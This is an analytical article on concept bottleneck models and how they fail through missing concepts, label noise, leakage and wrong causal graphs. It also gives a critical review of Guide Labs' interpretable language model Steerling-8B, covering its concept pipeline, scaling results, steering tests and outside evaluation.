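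A model that is only encouraged to follow a structure can recover when the structure is wrong, but there is no guarantee that it followed the structure. This suggests that strict structure will fail visibly, with bad answers, while loose structure will fail silently, with good answers and misleading explanations. The evidence supports this for missing concepts, but there are clear exceptions for the other errors.

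### A missing concept

Espinosa Zarlenga calls a concept set complete if the photograph X adds almost no information about the answer Y once you know the true concepts (I(Y; X | concepts) ≈ 0).

Suppose the right answer is "yes" when exactly one of two properties, A and C, is present. C is present in half of the images with A and half of those without it, and the list contains only A. Knowing whether A is present then doesn't help, because the answer is "yes" half the time either way. A strict bottleneck scores 50% however long it trains. An ordinary network can score 100%, so comparing the two shows that something is missing.

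A leaky model can hide C in its score for A:

| A | C | Right answer | Model's score for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | absent | yes | 0.95 |
| present | present | no | 0.85 |
| absent | present | yes | 0.15 |
| absent | absent | no | 0.05 |

If f answers "yes" to scores above 0.9 and to scores between 0.1 and 0.5, the model has perfect accuracy on the answer, and also on concept A once its scores are rounded. Yet its explanation shows only A, which alone gives no information about the answer. This encoding needs a nonlinear f, such as a multilayer network. A linear f has a single threshold, so it could get at most three of the four rows right.

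Correcting the concept reveals the code. When an expert confirms that A is present, its value changes from 0.85 to 1, and the model's answer changes from "no", which was right, to "yes". When A is corrected in every image, accuracy falls to 50%.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports a similar test on artificial data whose concept labels were deliberately useless for predicting the answer. A model with soft concepts was still highly accurate, but rounding the concepts reduced its accuracy to about 50%.

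De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, used a more realistic task. They trained models to predict shortness of breath on Asia, a standard artificial dataset with eight variables about lung disease, and then removed every concept except smoking.

| Model | All concepts | Smoking only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 71.0% | 71.0% |
| Concept bottleneck, linear f | 71.2% | 56.0% |
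| Stochastic concept bottleneck | 70.7% | 61.8% |
| Concept embedding | 71.1% | 69.7% |
| Causally reliable bottleneck | 71.4% | 70.8% |

The last two designs pass extra information from the input to the answer, and they lost almost no accuracy. De Felice and colleagues count this as a strength, which it is for accuracy, but someone who reads the one remaining concept, "smoker", learns very little about how those models reached their answers. The standard model's failure was easier to see, although its 56% looks bad only next to the ordinary network's 71%. Without that comparison, a designer might conclude that shortness of breath is hard to predict.

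### Wrong concept labels

Wrong labels are common. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 123 papers on concept models and found annotation errors or uncertain labels in six of the ten most popular datasets, including the bird photographs.

In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) measured the damage from wrong labels by flipping each concept label in the bird data with a fixed probability. They also corrupted the species labels at the same rate. Wrong concept labels alone did nearly as much damage as wrong concept and species labels together.

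| Labels flipped | Concepts right | Species right | Species right after correcting every concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.3% | 95.7% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

At 20% noise, the model still got more than 90% of concepts right, but its accuracy on species fell by a third. Average concept accuracy is misleading because the errors were concentrated in a few concepts. About 23% of the concepts lost more accuracy than average. At 40% noise, the model got these right only 40% of the time and the others 99%. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the most influence on the answer were all in this 23%.

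Park and colleagues suggest that label errors affect rare concepts most, and arithmetic supports this. Suppose 5% of birds have an orange tail. If 40% of the labels flip, 3% of all birds are correctly labeled as having one and 38% wrongly, so about 93% of the "orange tail" labels are false. These errors matter because a rare concept is often what distinguishes one species from another.

Even with every concept corrected, the model trained at 40% noise was less accurate than the cleanly trained model with no corrections. A correction replaces g's estimate but leaves the weights of f unchanged, and f had also learned from bad data. For one species of sparrow, f gave little weight to a grey back, which had been important in the clean model, and large weights to irrelevant concepts.

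Moderate noise is easier to deal with. At 20% noise, correcting the ten concepts the model was least certain about raised accuracy from 50.3% to 82.0%, while correcting ten random concepts raised it to 62.1%. Park and colleagues also tried sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for parameters where small changes barely raise the loss. Combining it with corrections to the ten least certain concepts gave 85.1% accuracy at 20% noise, but only 12.4% at 40% noise.

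### Training on labels that may be wrong

Training with the usual concept loss assumes that every label is correct. In *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assume only that the label is better than the model's own guess. They adapted their method from one that trains language models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. For each concept, the training program draws a value at random from the model's current probabilities. If the value differs from the label, training makes the label more likely; otherwise the model doesn't change.

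Let π be the probability the model gives to the label. The usual loss pushes the model towards the label with a strength of 1 − π, and the new loss pushes with an average strength of (1 − π)², which is never larger. Penaloza and colleagues use this to prove that wrong labels disturb the gradient of the new loss less than that of the usual loss.

The proof doesn't really explain why the method would work, because halving the usual loss would also satisfy it. How hard wrong labels push the model relative to right ones matters more. Suppose the model is 90% sure of the true value. Under the usual loss, a right label pushes with a strength of 0.1 and a wrong one with 0.9, which is nine times as hard. Under the new loss, the strengths are 0.01 and 0.81, so the wrong label pushes 81 times as hard. The case for the method therefore rests on the experiments.

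With the original bird labels, the new loss raised species accuracy from 75.3% to 80.0%. In a more realistic noise test, the researchers flipped more labels where annotators had been less confident, from 10% of the most confident labels to 40% of the least confident. Species accuracy in this test was 73.3% with the usual loss and 79.3% with the new one, which also improved concept detection. Experts' corrections still worked at moderate noise levels but became much less effective at 40% random noise. The method assumes that the final answers are labeled correctly, and it made concept detection slightly worse on photographs of faces.

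The usual model lost only two points in this noise test, far less than Park and colleagues' results would suggest. The two kinds of noise differ, but the training probably matters too. Penaloza and colleagues trained g and f jointly with correct species labels, so information about the species could shape the concept scores even where the concept labels were wrong. The concept scores still got worse, with the chance that the model ranked a bird with an attribute above one without it falling from 93.7% to 87.6%. Concept embedding models showed a similar pattern under random noise. Their answers held up much better than those of the standard design, but their concept detection on birds and animals dropped significantly. In these tests, the damage to the concepts was harder to detect from the answers of the looser designs.

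### Concepts supplied by foundation models

Foundation models are large models, such as CLIP, that developers train on broad data and reuse for many tasks. They can write the list of concepts, label the training images, or both. Cagliyan and colleagues object that the lists usually come from the class names alone, so they can leave out what is distinctive about a particular dataset's images.

Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, studied the labels separately by giving every model the same human-written list of concepts. They first compared the automatic labels with human ones, measuring precision (the share of a model's labels that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases it finds). On birds, the best labelling model had 97% precision and 90% recall. On celebrities' faces, the best figures were 69%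 and 67%. On computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes, which are easy for people to label, CLIP had 32% and 30%. They suspect that the labelling models had rarely seen such artificial images.

They then trained concept models on these labels. For the coloured shapes, the models had to say whether an image contained a red pill. The table shows F1 for the answers. For the concepts, it shows how often a model ranked an image with the concept above one without it. Random guessing would score 0.50 on this second measure.

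| Task and source of labels | Answers | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Red pill, human labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Red pill, label-free model using CLIP | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| Gender of a face, human labels | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Gender of a face, label-free model using CLIP | 0.99 | 0.41 |

On faces, the model with automatic labels gave better answers than the one with human labels, even though its concepts were much worse. Debole and colleagues also measured leakage by training simple classifiers to predict the answer from the predicted concepts and from the true ones, then comparing the results. The label-free model leaked heavily on the first two datasets but hardly at all on birds, although its bird concepts were just as poor. The low figure for birds is weak reassurance, because the measure counts only what the predicted concepts reveal beyond the true ones, and the true bird attributes already identify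 the species almost completely.

Skirzyński and colleagues found that correcting the concepts in such a model can make it less accurate. They generated pictures of fictional robots and sorted them into two types with a rule based on body parts, so they knew the true value of every concept. An ordinary network classified 88% of the robots correctly. A concept model with labels from CLIP classified 71.9% correctly, and its accuracy fell to 53.6% when the researchers replaced all its concept values with the true ones.

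### False relations between concepts

The standard bottleneck estimates each concept separately and connects all of them directly to the answer. This design already makes an often false assumption about how they relate. De Felice and colleagues give the example of a lung cancer diagnosis based on smoking and coughing. Coughing, like the swelling in the knee model, helps predict the disease but doesn't cause it.

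*Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) learns the relations from the data, so a correction to one concept also updates related ones. As *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) explains, the model predicts both an average value for every concept, here a logit, and a covariance matrix, which describes how the logits vary together. If an expert changes the logit of concept a from its average μₐ to zₐ, the estimate for a related concept b moves to

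μ_b + (σ_ab / σₐ²)·(zₐ − μₐ),

where σ_ab is the covariance of the two logits and σₐ² is the variance of the first.

Suppose a is "grey wings", b is "grey back" and the ratio is 0.8. An expert who raises the logit for grey wings by 3 also raises the one for grey back by 2.4. If the grey back logit was −1, the probability of a grey back goes from 27% to 80%. This is an improvement for most birds in the training data, but for a new species with grey wings and a brown back, correcting the wings introduces an error about the back. Nobody drew this relation, so an expert could not have spotted it in a diagram. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) extends the idea to a side channel, so a correction also changes unnamed numbers that nobody can check.

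Causally reliable concept bottleneck models use an explicit graph, in which an arrow from smoking to bronchitis means that smoking causes bronchitis. They compute each concept as a weighted sum of its direct causes, so correcting one concept affects only the concepts further along the arrows. A second network calculates new weights for each input.

These flexible weights make the model accurate whatever the graph looks like. Suppose the graph wrongly gives shortness of breath a single cause, a recent trip to Asia, which has a value of 0.5 for some patient. The second network can produce a weight of 4 if the right output is 2, or −4 if the right output is −2. De Felice and colleagues prove more generally that the model can approximate any function with any graph. They also tested it by reversing, adding or deleting connections at random in five datasets. Accuracy was at most 1.6 percentage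 points lower when they altered all the connections than when they altered 5% of them.

A thoroughly wrong graph gives practically the same accuracy as a good one. De Felice and colleagues describe this as robustness, but it means that someone who wants to learn from the graph can't use accuracy to judge whether it is right. The result is also an exception to the idea that a model with strict structure fails visibly when the structure is wrong. The arrows are fixed, but the weights are free enough that the arrows hardly constrain the answer.

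Wrong graphs are likely in practice. Observations alone usually can't determine a unique graph, since two concepts that rise and fall together fit an arrow in either direction. De Felice and colleagues used a statistical search to find the connections and a language model with access to documents to settle the doubtful ones. The resulting graph had one mistaken connection for the Asia dataset, whose true graph has eight connections, and 22 for a weather dataset, whose true graph has 66. Connecting every concept straight to the answer gave far more mistakes, 11 and 117.

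The graph matters more once people correct concepts. In one experiment, the models had to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even. All the odd digits were green in training, and all the even ones were green in the test. The statistical search found a connection between colour and the answer, and the language model correctly removed it. All the models did badly on the test images at first. When the researchers supplied the true digit, the causal model got about 90% right and improved more than any model that had kept the connection.

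Another experiment concerned biased hiring. In the data, attractiveness affected the hiring decision only through a concept called "qualified". When "qualified" was held fixed, changing "attractive" had no effect on the causal model's decision, but it still considerably affected the decision of a stochastic concept bottleneck model. The causal model's structure guarantees its result, because "attractive" can reach the decision only through "qualified". However, the model's weights still come from the photograph, so a person's looks might influence the decision through the weights. The test could not have detected this because it changed the concept "attractive" while leaving the photograph the same.

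A plain fixed constraint can also do harm without an obvious drop in accuracy. In Skirzyński and colleagues' robot classification task, having knees is evidence against one of the two types. The researchers imagined a designer who wrongly forbids a negative weight for knees, which sets the weight to zero. Training accuracy fell only from 93.0% to 91.5%. On new robots the constraint helped at first, because the concept detector recognised knees no better than chance and the constrained model ignored them. The harm appeared when the researchers replaced every detected concept with its true value, which improved the unconstrained model by about eight points and the constrained one by only one or two.

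### Boundaries in the wrong place

The robots also give an example of concepts that are too specific. The true rule depends on whether a robot's feet are pointy or flat, and each kind comes in five shapes. The training pictures contained six of the ten shapes. Skirzyński and colleagues assumed that annotators would list these six shapes as separate concepts without noticing the distinction between pointy and flat.

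A robot with a seventh foot shape gets "no" for all six concepts, so a strict model has no information about whether its feet are pointy or flat. Correcting the concepts doesn't help, because "no" is already the right value for each. With every concept corrected, the model identified 92% of the robots with familiar feet and 77% of those with new ones. A model with the single concept "pointy or flat" identified 93% of the familiar group and 91% of the new one.

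This failure is easy to miss, even though the model is fairly strict. The new shapes made up 40% of the test pictures, yet overall accuracy after correction was only about two points below the ordinary network's. If the test pictures had contained only the six shapes used in training, nobody would have noticed it.

Looser designs did not solve the problem. A concept embedding model did represent the new feet, but in a form that f had never learned to use. A probe trained on robots with the new shapes could tell pointy feet from flat ones 99% of the time, but one trained on familiar shapes was right only 30–90% of the time on the new ones. Another design shares one representation of the image between the concepts and the answer. Removing the badly chosen concepts from its training loss made it eight points more accurate. Data can correct a mistaken preference only if they contain evidence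 against it, and the six familiar foot shapes gave no evidence about the other four.

Concepts can also be too coarse. If one concept covers both large and small bone spurs but the grade depends on their size, the effect is the same as a missing concept. Gradient routing has a related difficulty when people try to separate abilities that are entangled.

### Which errors accuracy can detect

Low accuracy on the answers can reveal a problem, but high accuracy rules out very little:

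| Error | Accuracy drops if | Accuracy can stay high if |
|---|---|---|
| Missing concept | concepts are hard and there is no side channel | scores leak or a side channel exists |
| Wrong labels | there are many, and the answer depends on the affected concepts | the answers' own labels can shape the concept scores |
| False relations | the model cannot compensate, or the relations change after training | weights adapt to each input, or the model detects the concept badly anyway |
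| Misplaced boundaries | the test includes cases that the concepts fail to separate | the test resembles the training data |

Two models can have nearly the same task and concept accuracy but respond very differently when their concepts are corrected. Parisini and colleagues compared two models trained on the same artificial table of data. The first got 99.0% of the answers and 99.3% of the concepts right, and the second got 99.1% and 99.5%. After all the concepts were corrected, the first did as well as a predictor f trained on the true concepts from the start, while the second scored 30 points lower.

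Correcting all the concepts on a test set is therefore a useful check, if the set has reliable concept labels. The comparison with an f trained on true concepts matters because an f of the wrong form would do badly even without leakage. Parisini and colleagues regard a shortfall as certain evidence of leakage in ordinary concept bottleneck models, but a good result doesn't rule it out. In concept embedding models the check can mislead, because models with more leakage sometimes respond better to correction.

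Skirzyński and colleagues used a check that needs no concept labels. They rounded the model's concept scores to 0 or 1 and passed those to f. Rounding doesn't change whether the model predicts that a concept is present, but with automatically labelled concepts it lowered accuracy about as much as correcting the scores to their true values had. This shows that the models' accuracy depended on the exact scores. Rounding also removes real uncertainty about whether a concept is present, so a small drop in accuracy is hard to interpret.

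Neither check would reveal an arrow that points the wrong way between two concepts that always occur together. To find that error, someone has to change one of them in the world and see whether the other changes too.

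## Whether built-in concepts hold up in a large language model, and what they cost

Most of the concept models discussed above are image classifiers with at most a few hundred concepts. A language model needs far more, because almost any subject can come up in its training text. The largest attempt so far to supply them is Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs built and describes in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Nearly all the published results come from the company's own tests, and it has a commercial interest in them. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) announces a platform that runs on the model.

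### Drawing 33,732 concepts from documents

Nobody could write a list of this length by hand, so Guide Labs built a pipeline called Atlas to extract one from text. It has three stages:

1. **Tagging.** The researchers sampled 6.6 million documents and cut them into 44 million chunks, typically a few sentences long. Mistral Small, an existing language model with 24 billion parameters, gave each chunk 10–15 short tags for such things as its topic, purpose and tone. This produced about 14 million different tags.
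2. **Grouping.** A clustering program sorted the tags into 80,000 groups with similar meanings, such as "missing pet", "missing pet incident" and "missing dog". The researchers discarded about 17,000 groups that Mistral judged incoherent. Mistral wrote a name and a one-sentence description for each of the others, and the researchers merged near-duplicates.
3. **Labelling.** A much smaller model learned to recognise the concepts and then labelled all 1.5 trillion tokens of training text.

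The final list has 33,732 entries, of which about 38% concern science, 15% technology and 8% medicine. These proportions reflect the documents rather than anyone's view of what matters. The researchers supplied only about 126 entries, including 80 tones and eight categories relevant to AI alignment. People designed the procedure and checked samples, but a language model wrote almost all the names.

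The labels are noisy. Mistral rated how clearly each concept was present in its chunk, from 1 (absent) to 5 (central). Concepts from the original tags averaged 3.50, but those the smaller model assigned to new text averaged 2.94. Steerling-8B learned from labels of the second kind. On small matched samples, people's ratings were about 0.4 points higher than Mistral's.

Guide Labs also tested whether the names make sense to people. For each of 100 concepts, the researchers listed the words with the highest lift, P(w | c) / P(w), which is the frequency of word w in text labelled with concept c divided by its frequency in all text. Nine people saw only these words, wrote their own name for the concept and rated how coherent the words were. The participants found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases, a borderline one in 27% and none in 17%.

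Eight people then rated several possible names for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where each name came from. On a scale from 1 to 5, Mistral's names averaged 3.98 and the human names 3.50. Names taken from similar but distinct concepts averaged 2.72 or less, so the raters were distinguishing names that fit from names that were merely plausible. This is good evidence that Mistral can name a group of words sensibly. But the ratings cover only about one in a thousand of the concepts, and they test whether the names fit the labelled text, not whether Steerling-8B uses the concepts as named.

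### How the concept module splits each score

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It learns by filling in masked tokens, and it writes in blocks of 64 tokens instead of strictly one token after another. For each position, its 32 layers compute a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers. In an ordinary language model, h goes straight to the output layer, which multiplies it by a list of weights W_y to give each possible token y a score, h·W_y. Steerling-8B first divides h into three parts:

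h = k̂ + û + ε.

- **Named concepts** make up k̂ = Σ kᵢKᵢ. A small network estimates an activation kᵢ between 0 and 1 for each concept, and Kᵢ is a list of 4,096 numbers, or direction, that the model learns for that concept.
- **Unnamed concepts** make up û = Σ uⱼUⱼ. There are 101,196 of these, three for every named one, and training determines what they respond to.
- **The residual** ε is everything in h that the concepts leave out.

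The output layer is linear, so the score of each token splits in the same way:

score_y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y.

The first two terms split further into one exact contribution per concept, as in an image model with a linear f.

However, the split is exact for any activations, because the residual makes up the difference. Suppose the small network wrongly detects the concept "missing pets" in a text about tax law. The named part k̂ is then wrong, but ε changes by the same amount in the opposite direction, and the model writes the same words. The paper acknowledges in an appendix that the state passed to the output layer equals h "identically". Barbiero (2026), in *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures*, diagrams the design and also concludes that Steerling is "a residual model". Barbiero is not fully independent, since Guide Labs thanks him for feedback on its paper.

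Steerling-8B is a hybrid with two side channels, the unnamed concepts and the residual. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* therefore overstates the module's role in claiming that it "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts". Training does discourage reliance on the residual by randomly dropping it, at a rate of 10% in the main run and 30% later, so the output layer has to make some predictions mostly from the concepts.

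### Four losses and a supply of true concepts

Training minimises the sum of four losses, with equal weights:

- **The language loss** measures how badly the model predicts the masked tokens.
- **The concept loss** compares the named activations with the labels. A label says that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk but not where, so the training program computes the probability that it occurs at least once, 1 − Π(1 − kₜ), from its activation kₜ on each masked token. Activations of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 on three tokens give 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.64.
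- **The reconstruction loss** trains the unnamed concepts to reproduce whatever the correct named concepts would leave out of h.
- **The independence loss** penalises the unnamed part for varying together with the named part. It detects only linear relations, so the two parts could still share information in more complicated ways.

None of these losses directly rewards the model for using named concepts instead of unnamed ones. The reconstruction loss trains the unnamed concepts to encode everything the labels don't capture.

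The language loss can also cause leakage through the named activations, as in jointly trained image models. To limit this, the training program sometimes replaces the named activations with the labels before the model predicts any tokens. When it does, a code hidden in an activation can't help the model predict them. The probability of replacement starts at 1, as in Koh and colleagues' independent training, and falls to 0.5 by the middle of the main run.

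A trial with smaller models suggests that these replacements matter. For each concept, the researchers took the tokens whose scores its direction raised most, and Mistral rated from 1 to 5 how well they matched the concept's name. This rating, which the paper calls known concept alignment, reached about 3.7 when the replacement probability stayed at 0.5, but only about 2.6 when the probability fell to zero. Language ability was the same in both cases, so benchmark scores alone would not have revealed the damage to the concepts.

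The paper doesn't measure leakage itself. Skirzyński and colleagues' rounding check would be a simple way to measure it, if the unnamed part and the residual were held fixed.

### What a concept contribution of 0.876 means

Guide Labs measures how far predictions depend on the concept module with a figure it calls concept contribution:

(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|).

The concept contribution averages 0.876 for the base model, the version before instruction training. This includes both named and unnamed concepts, so it does not mean that people can read nearly nine-tenths of each prediction. For example, if named concepts contribute 2.1 to a score, unnamed ones 3.4 and the residual 0.8, the concept contribution is 5.5/6.3, or 87%, but the named concepts supply only a third of the total.

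Neither *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* nor the release announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), gives the actual split between named and unnamed concepts in its text. The announcement gives their combined share as "over 84%". The base model can use up to 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts for each token, so the unnamed ones may well supply the larger part.

The absolute values in the formula cause another problem, because contributions that cancel out still count. If the named concepts add 4 to a score, the unnamed ones subtract 4 and the residual adds 1, the final score is 1. The concepts have no net effect on it, yet the concept contribution is 8/9, or 89%.

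Removing parts of the model is a more direct test. Guide Labs reports that dropping the residual from the trained model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. That is encouraging, but the unnamed concepts remained in place. Dropping them too would show how well the model performs with the named concepts alone, but neither publication reports that result.

People can try to name the other concepts after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) identifies concepts for British spelling, typographic errors, broken text encoding and the word "you" in six languages. Hardly anyone would have listed broken text encoding in advance, which supports the argument for letting some concepts form in training. But these names are interpretations of what the model learned, so they need the same checks as names for parts of any other network.

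Two further measures concern the named concepts. The concept loss is 0.002, but a low loss is easy to achieve when nearly all the concepts are absent from any given chunk. Suppose a chunk has eight labels, roughly the average in Guide Labs' check of its labelling model. A program that ignored the text and gave every concept the same tiny probability would then have a loss of about 0.0022. Guide Labs also reports that the model ranks text with a concept above text without it about 96% of the time, which is a better sign.

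The base model's known concept alignment is 3.77, on a scale where 3 means the tokens partly represent the concept and 4 means they mostly do. Mistral gave the scores and also named the concepts, so a different judge would have been a stronger check.

### Whether the cost grows with the model

To measure how the concept module affects loss, the researchers trained four families of models, covering ordinary next-token prediction and diffusion, each with and without the module. For each of four computing budgets, they compared several model sizes to estimate the lowest achievable loss. They then fitted the curve L = a·C^α, where L is the lowest loss and C is the amount of computation.

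| Type of model | α without concepts | α with concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 | −0.070 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 |

A more negative α means that the loss falls faster as computation grows. If these curves continued, models with concepts would eventually reach a lower loss than ordinary ones. Guide Labs doesn't claim this, because the smallest concept models have an artificially high loss, which makes the curve too steep. Their loss is higher because the concept module takes up so much of the model, accounting for 89% of all the parameters when the backbone has 10 million.

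The paper concludes that the module adds a small, fixed offset to the loss rather than a growing penalty. The fits suggest that the gap in loss did not widen over the range tested, but the paper tabulates only the slopes, not the gap itself. The range is also narrower than the "three orders of magnitude" stated in the abstract. The listed compute budgets run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, a factor of about 50, and those for the concept models cover a factor of about 30.

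Steerling-8B is a better test, since its training took 7.6 × 10²² operations, almost 250 times as many as the largest run in the experiment. A curve fitted to the small diffusion models with concepts predicted a loss of 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72. This is fairly close, which suggests that such models scale predictably. The comparison doesn't show how much the concepts hurt performance at this size, because Guide Labs did not train the same 8B model without them.

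The researchers also used the small models to predict Steerling-8B's interpretability scores. They made one set of predictions from the amount of computation alone, and another from the numbers of parameters and training tokens as separate variables.

| Measure | Predicted from computation | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
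| Independence loss | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Known concept alignment | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

The paper's most surprising result is that all four measures improved with scale among the small models (for the two losses, lower is better). Guide Labs emphasises that Steerling-8B's independence loss was lower than predicted from computation alone. But the other fit matched the small models more closely and predicted a much lower loss, so by that fit Steerling-8B did considerably worse than expected. The rise in concept contribution among the larger models is also hard to interpret, because it could come entirely from the unnamed concepts.

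### Parameters and benchmark scores

The module makes up about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. With the same list of concepts, its size grows in proportion to the length of the hidden state, while the rest of the network grows roughly with the square of that length times the number of layers. Its share would therefore fall below 1% in the largest models.

A larger model may need a longer list of named concepts, and Guide Labs hopes to reach millions. Each named concept needs 4,096 weights to detect it and another 4,096 numbers for its direction, so a million would take 8.2 billion parameters, as many as the whole of Steerling-8B. The researchers already store the unnamed directions in a compressed form about 15 times smaller, so they could perhaps compress the named ones too. In a small trial, this compression did not affect language ability but lowered the concept contribution from about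 0.90 to 0.80.

Labelling the training text also adds some computation, though probably not much. The labelling model has about 0.6 billion parameters. At the usual rough figure of two operations per parameter for each token, running it on 1.5 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, or 2–3% of the computation used to train Steerling-8B. Training a weight-sparse model requires far more computation than this labelling does.

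The table compares Steerling-8B's average benchmark scores with those of open models of similar size. The base and instruction-trained versions were tested on different sets of benchmarks, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not listed |
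| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base version is about six points, or 11%, below the average of the others, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Guide Labs calls this competitive, which is reasonable for the base model. The instruction-trained version is about 12 points below its peers' average and well behind the three strongest. For example, it solves 49% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 75–79% for those three.

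These comparisons show that a model with this module can have useful language ability. They can't isolate how much the concepts reduce performance, because the models also differ in their training data and in how much computation they used. The other models date from 2023 to 2025, so even if Steerling-8B matched them, it would still be far behind the best current models.

### What went wrong in the main training run

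The most direct way to make the concepts account for every prediction is to remove the residual, so Guide Labs trained a small model without one from the start. The concept contribution became 1.0 by definition, but accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning where guessing gets 25%, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. The loss was also much higher throughout training. Guide Labs kept the residual because it could not tell how this penalty would grow in a larger model. The experiment is probably the paper's clearest evidence of how much a strict bottleneck would hurt performance, though even this model allowed unnamed concepts.

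The named and unnamed concepts also became entangled late in the run. The independence loss stayed low at first, then rose to a peak of about 2.7 in the last third. By then the training program was masking most of the text and supplying true concepts less often, so the model had to rely more on its own estimates. This had not happened in the small trials.

Some other failures had little to do with the concepts. Heavy masking late in the run lowered the model's MMLU score by about a quarter from its best, and the training data contained too little mathematics and code.

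The concepts also gave poorer control than the researchers expected. To steer the model towards a concept, they added its direction Kᵢ to the hidden state in the later layers while the model was writing, which makes words associated with the concept more likely. They tested 72 random concepts on a late version of the model and compared steering with putting the concept's name and description in the prompt. Mistral rated each text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and from 0 to 2 for quality.

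| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |

The harmonic mean is low if either score is low. Steering expressed the concepts slightly more strongly than prompting did but made the text much worse, so its overall score was lower.

For about a third of the concepts, the activation stayed near zero however strongly the researchers added the direction. The model's text could therefore move towards a subject while the concept with that name appeared inactive, which is a serious problem for anyone trying to read the model. Guide Labs attributes the near-zero activations to the absence of such interventions in training. The design allows this mismatch because the weights that detect a concept are separate from the direction that expresses it, and none of the four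 losses requires the detector to respond to that direction.

Subtracting the direction for "academic and commercial publishing" to suppress that concept lowered the scores of publishing words, but it also raised the scores of unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints". The researchers changed the method so that it lowers only the scores that the direction had raised.

### What later training repaired

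Guide Labs trained the model for another 150 billion tokens to repair these faults, with less masking and more mathematics and code. It gradually stopped supplying the true concepts, since no labels are available when people use the model. It also added a penalty for overlap between the residual and the named concepts.

Four short training phases taught the model to respond to steering. The training program added a concept's direction at tokens that express the concept, then applied two new losses. One rewarded high activation of that concept, and the other rewarded giving more probability to the concept's characteristic words.

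| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 29.8% | 46.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 14.0% | 44.4% |
| Independence loss | 1.907 | 1.546 |
| Concept contribution | 0.851 | 0.876 |
| Known concept alignment | 3.73 | 3.77 |
| Steering: concept | 1.072 | 1.247 |
| Steering: quality | 0.972 | 1.064 |
| Steering: harmonic mean | 1.020 | 1.148 |

The repair of language ability clearly succeeded, but interpretability improved less. Steering improved but still scored slightly below the 1.156 that prompting had achieved on the earlier version. The paper doesn't give a new score for prompting, which may also have improved as the model's language ability recovered.

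The steering phases explain only part of the gain. In a shorter trial on 10 billion tokens, the harmonic mean reached 1.088 without them and 1.189 with them, with little change in benchmark scores. Some of the improvement in the concept score may also come from the model using more of each concept's characteristic words, which training now rewards directly. In the trial, the target concepts became active after a single intervention, but the paper doesn't report what share of the full list responds in the final model.

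Instruction training then undid some of the repair. The independence loss rose to 2.863, above its late peak in the main run, although concept contribution and known concept alignment also rose slightly, to 0.893 and 3.81. This phase left out the steering losses, and the paper reports no steering scores for the resulting model. This gap is important because Guide Labs' platform uses the instruction-trained version.

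### Tests and criticism from outside

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested whether editing a model's concepts could correct its dangerous medical mistakes. They ran Steerling-8B on 400 descriptions of patients or messages from them. Doctors had judged that 144 of these involved a hazard, and the model detected only 51 of the hazards. For each case, they compared the hazards of that kind that the model caught with those it missed, and selected the 20 named concepts whose activations differed most. They then overwrote those activations and ran the model again.

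The edits were tested on 132 hazards that a doctor had written for the study. The model had missed 85 of them and caught 47. Setting the selected concepts to zero, which worked better than the other edits to those concepts, corrected 17 misses but broke 25 correct detections. Setting random concepts to zero corrected 26 and broke 29, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.84). So choosing relevant concepts gave no measurable advantage.

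This is the most useful outside test so far, but it doesn't show that the named concepts have no effect. The researchers chose concepts by their statistical association with correct answers, not by their meaning. They also overwrote the concepts instead of adding directions, the method Guide Labs had trained the model for. The original answers were sampled with some randomness, so a rerun without any edit would probably have changed some of them. The model had caught 36% of these hazards, so new answers independent of the originals would correct about 36% of the misses and turn 64% of the detections into misses. Editing random concepts produced similar rates, 31% and 62%, so a rerun without edits would have been a good control.

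Basu and colleagues also steered Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary language model. They computed a direction from the difference between its hidden states for hazards it caught and hazards it missed. Adding this direction at a high strength corrected 19 of 79 misses and turned 4 of 65 correct detections into misses. The two models differ in many ways, but in this test a direction computed after training worked better than built-in concepts.

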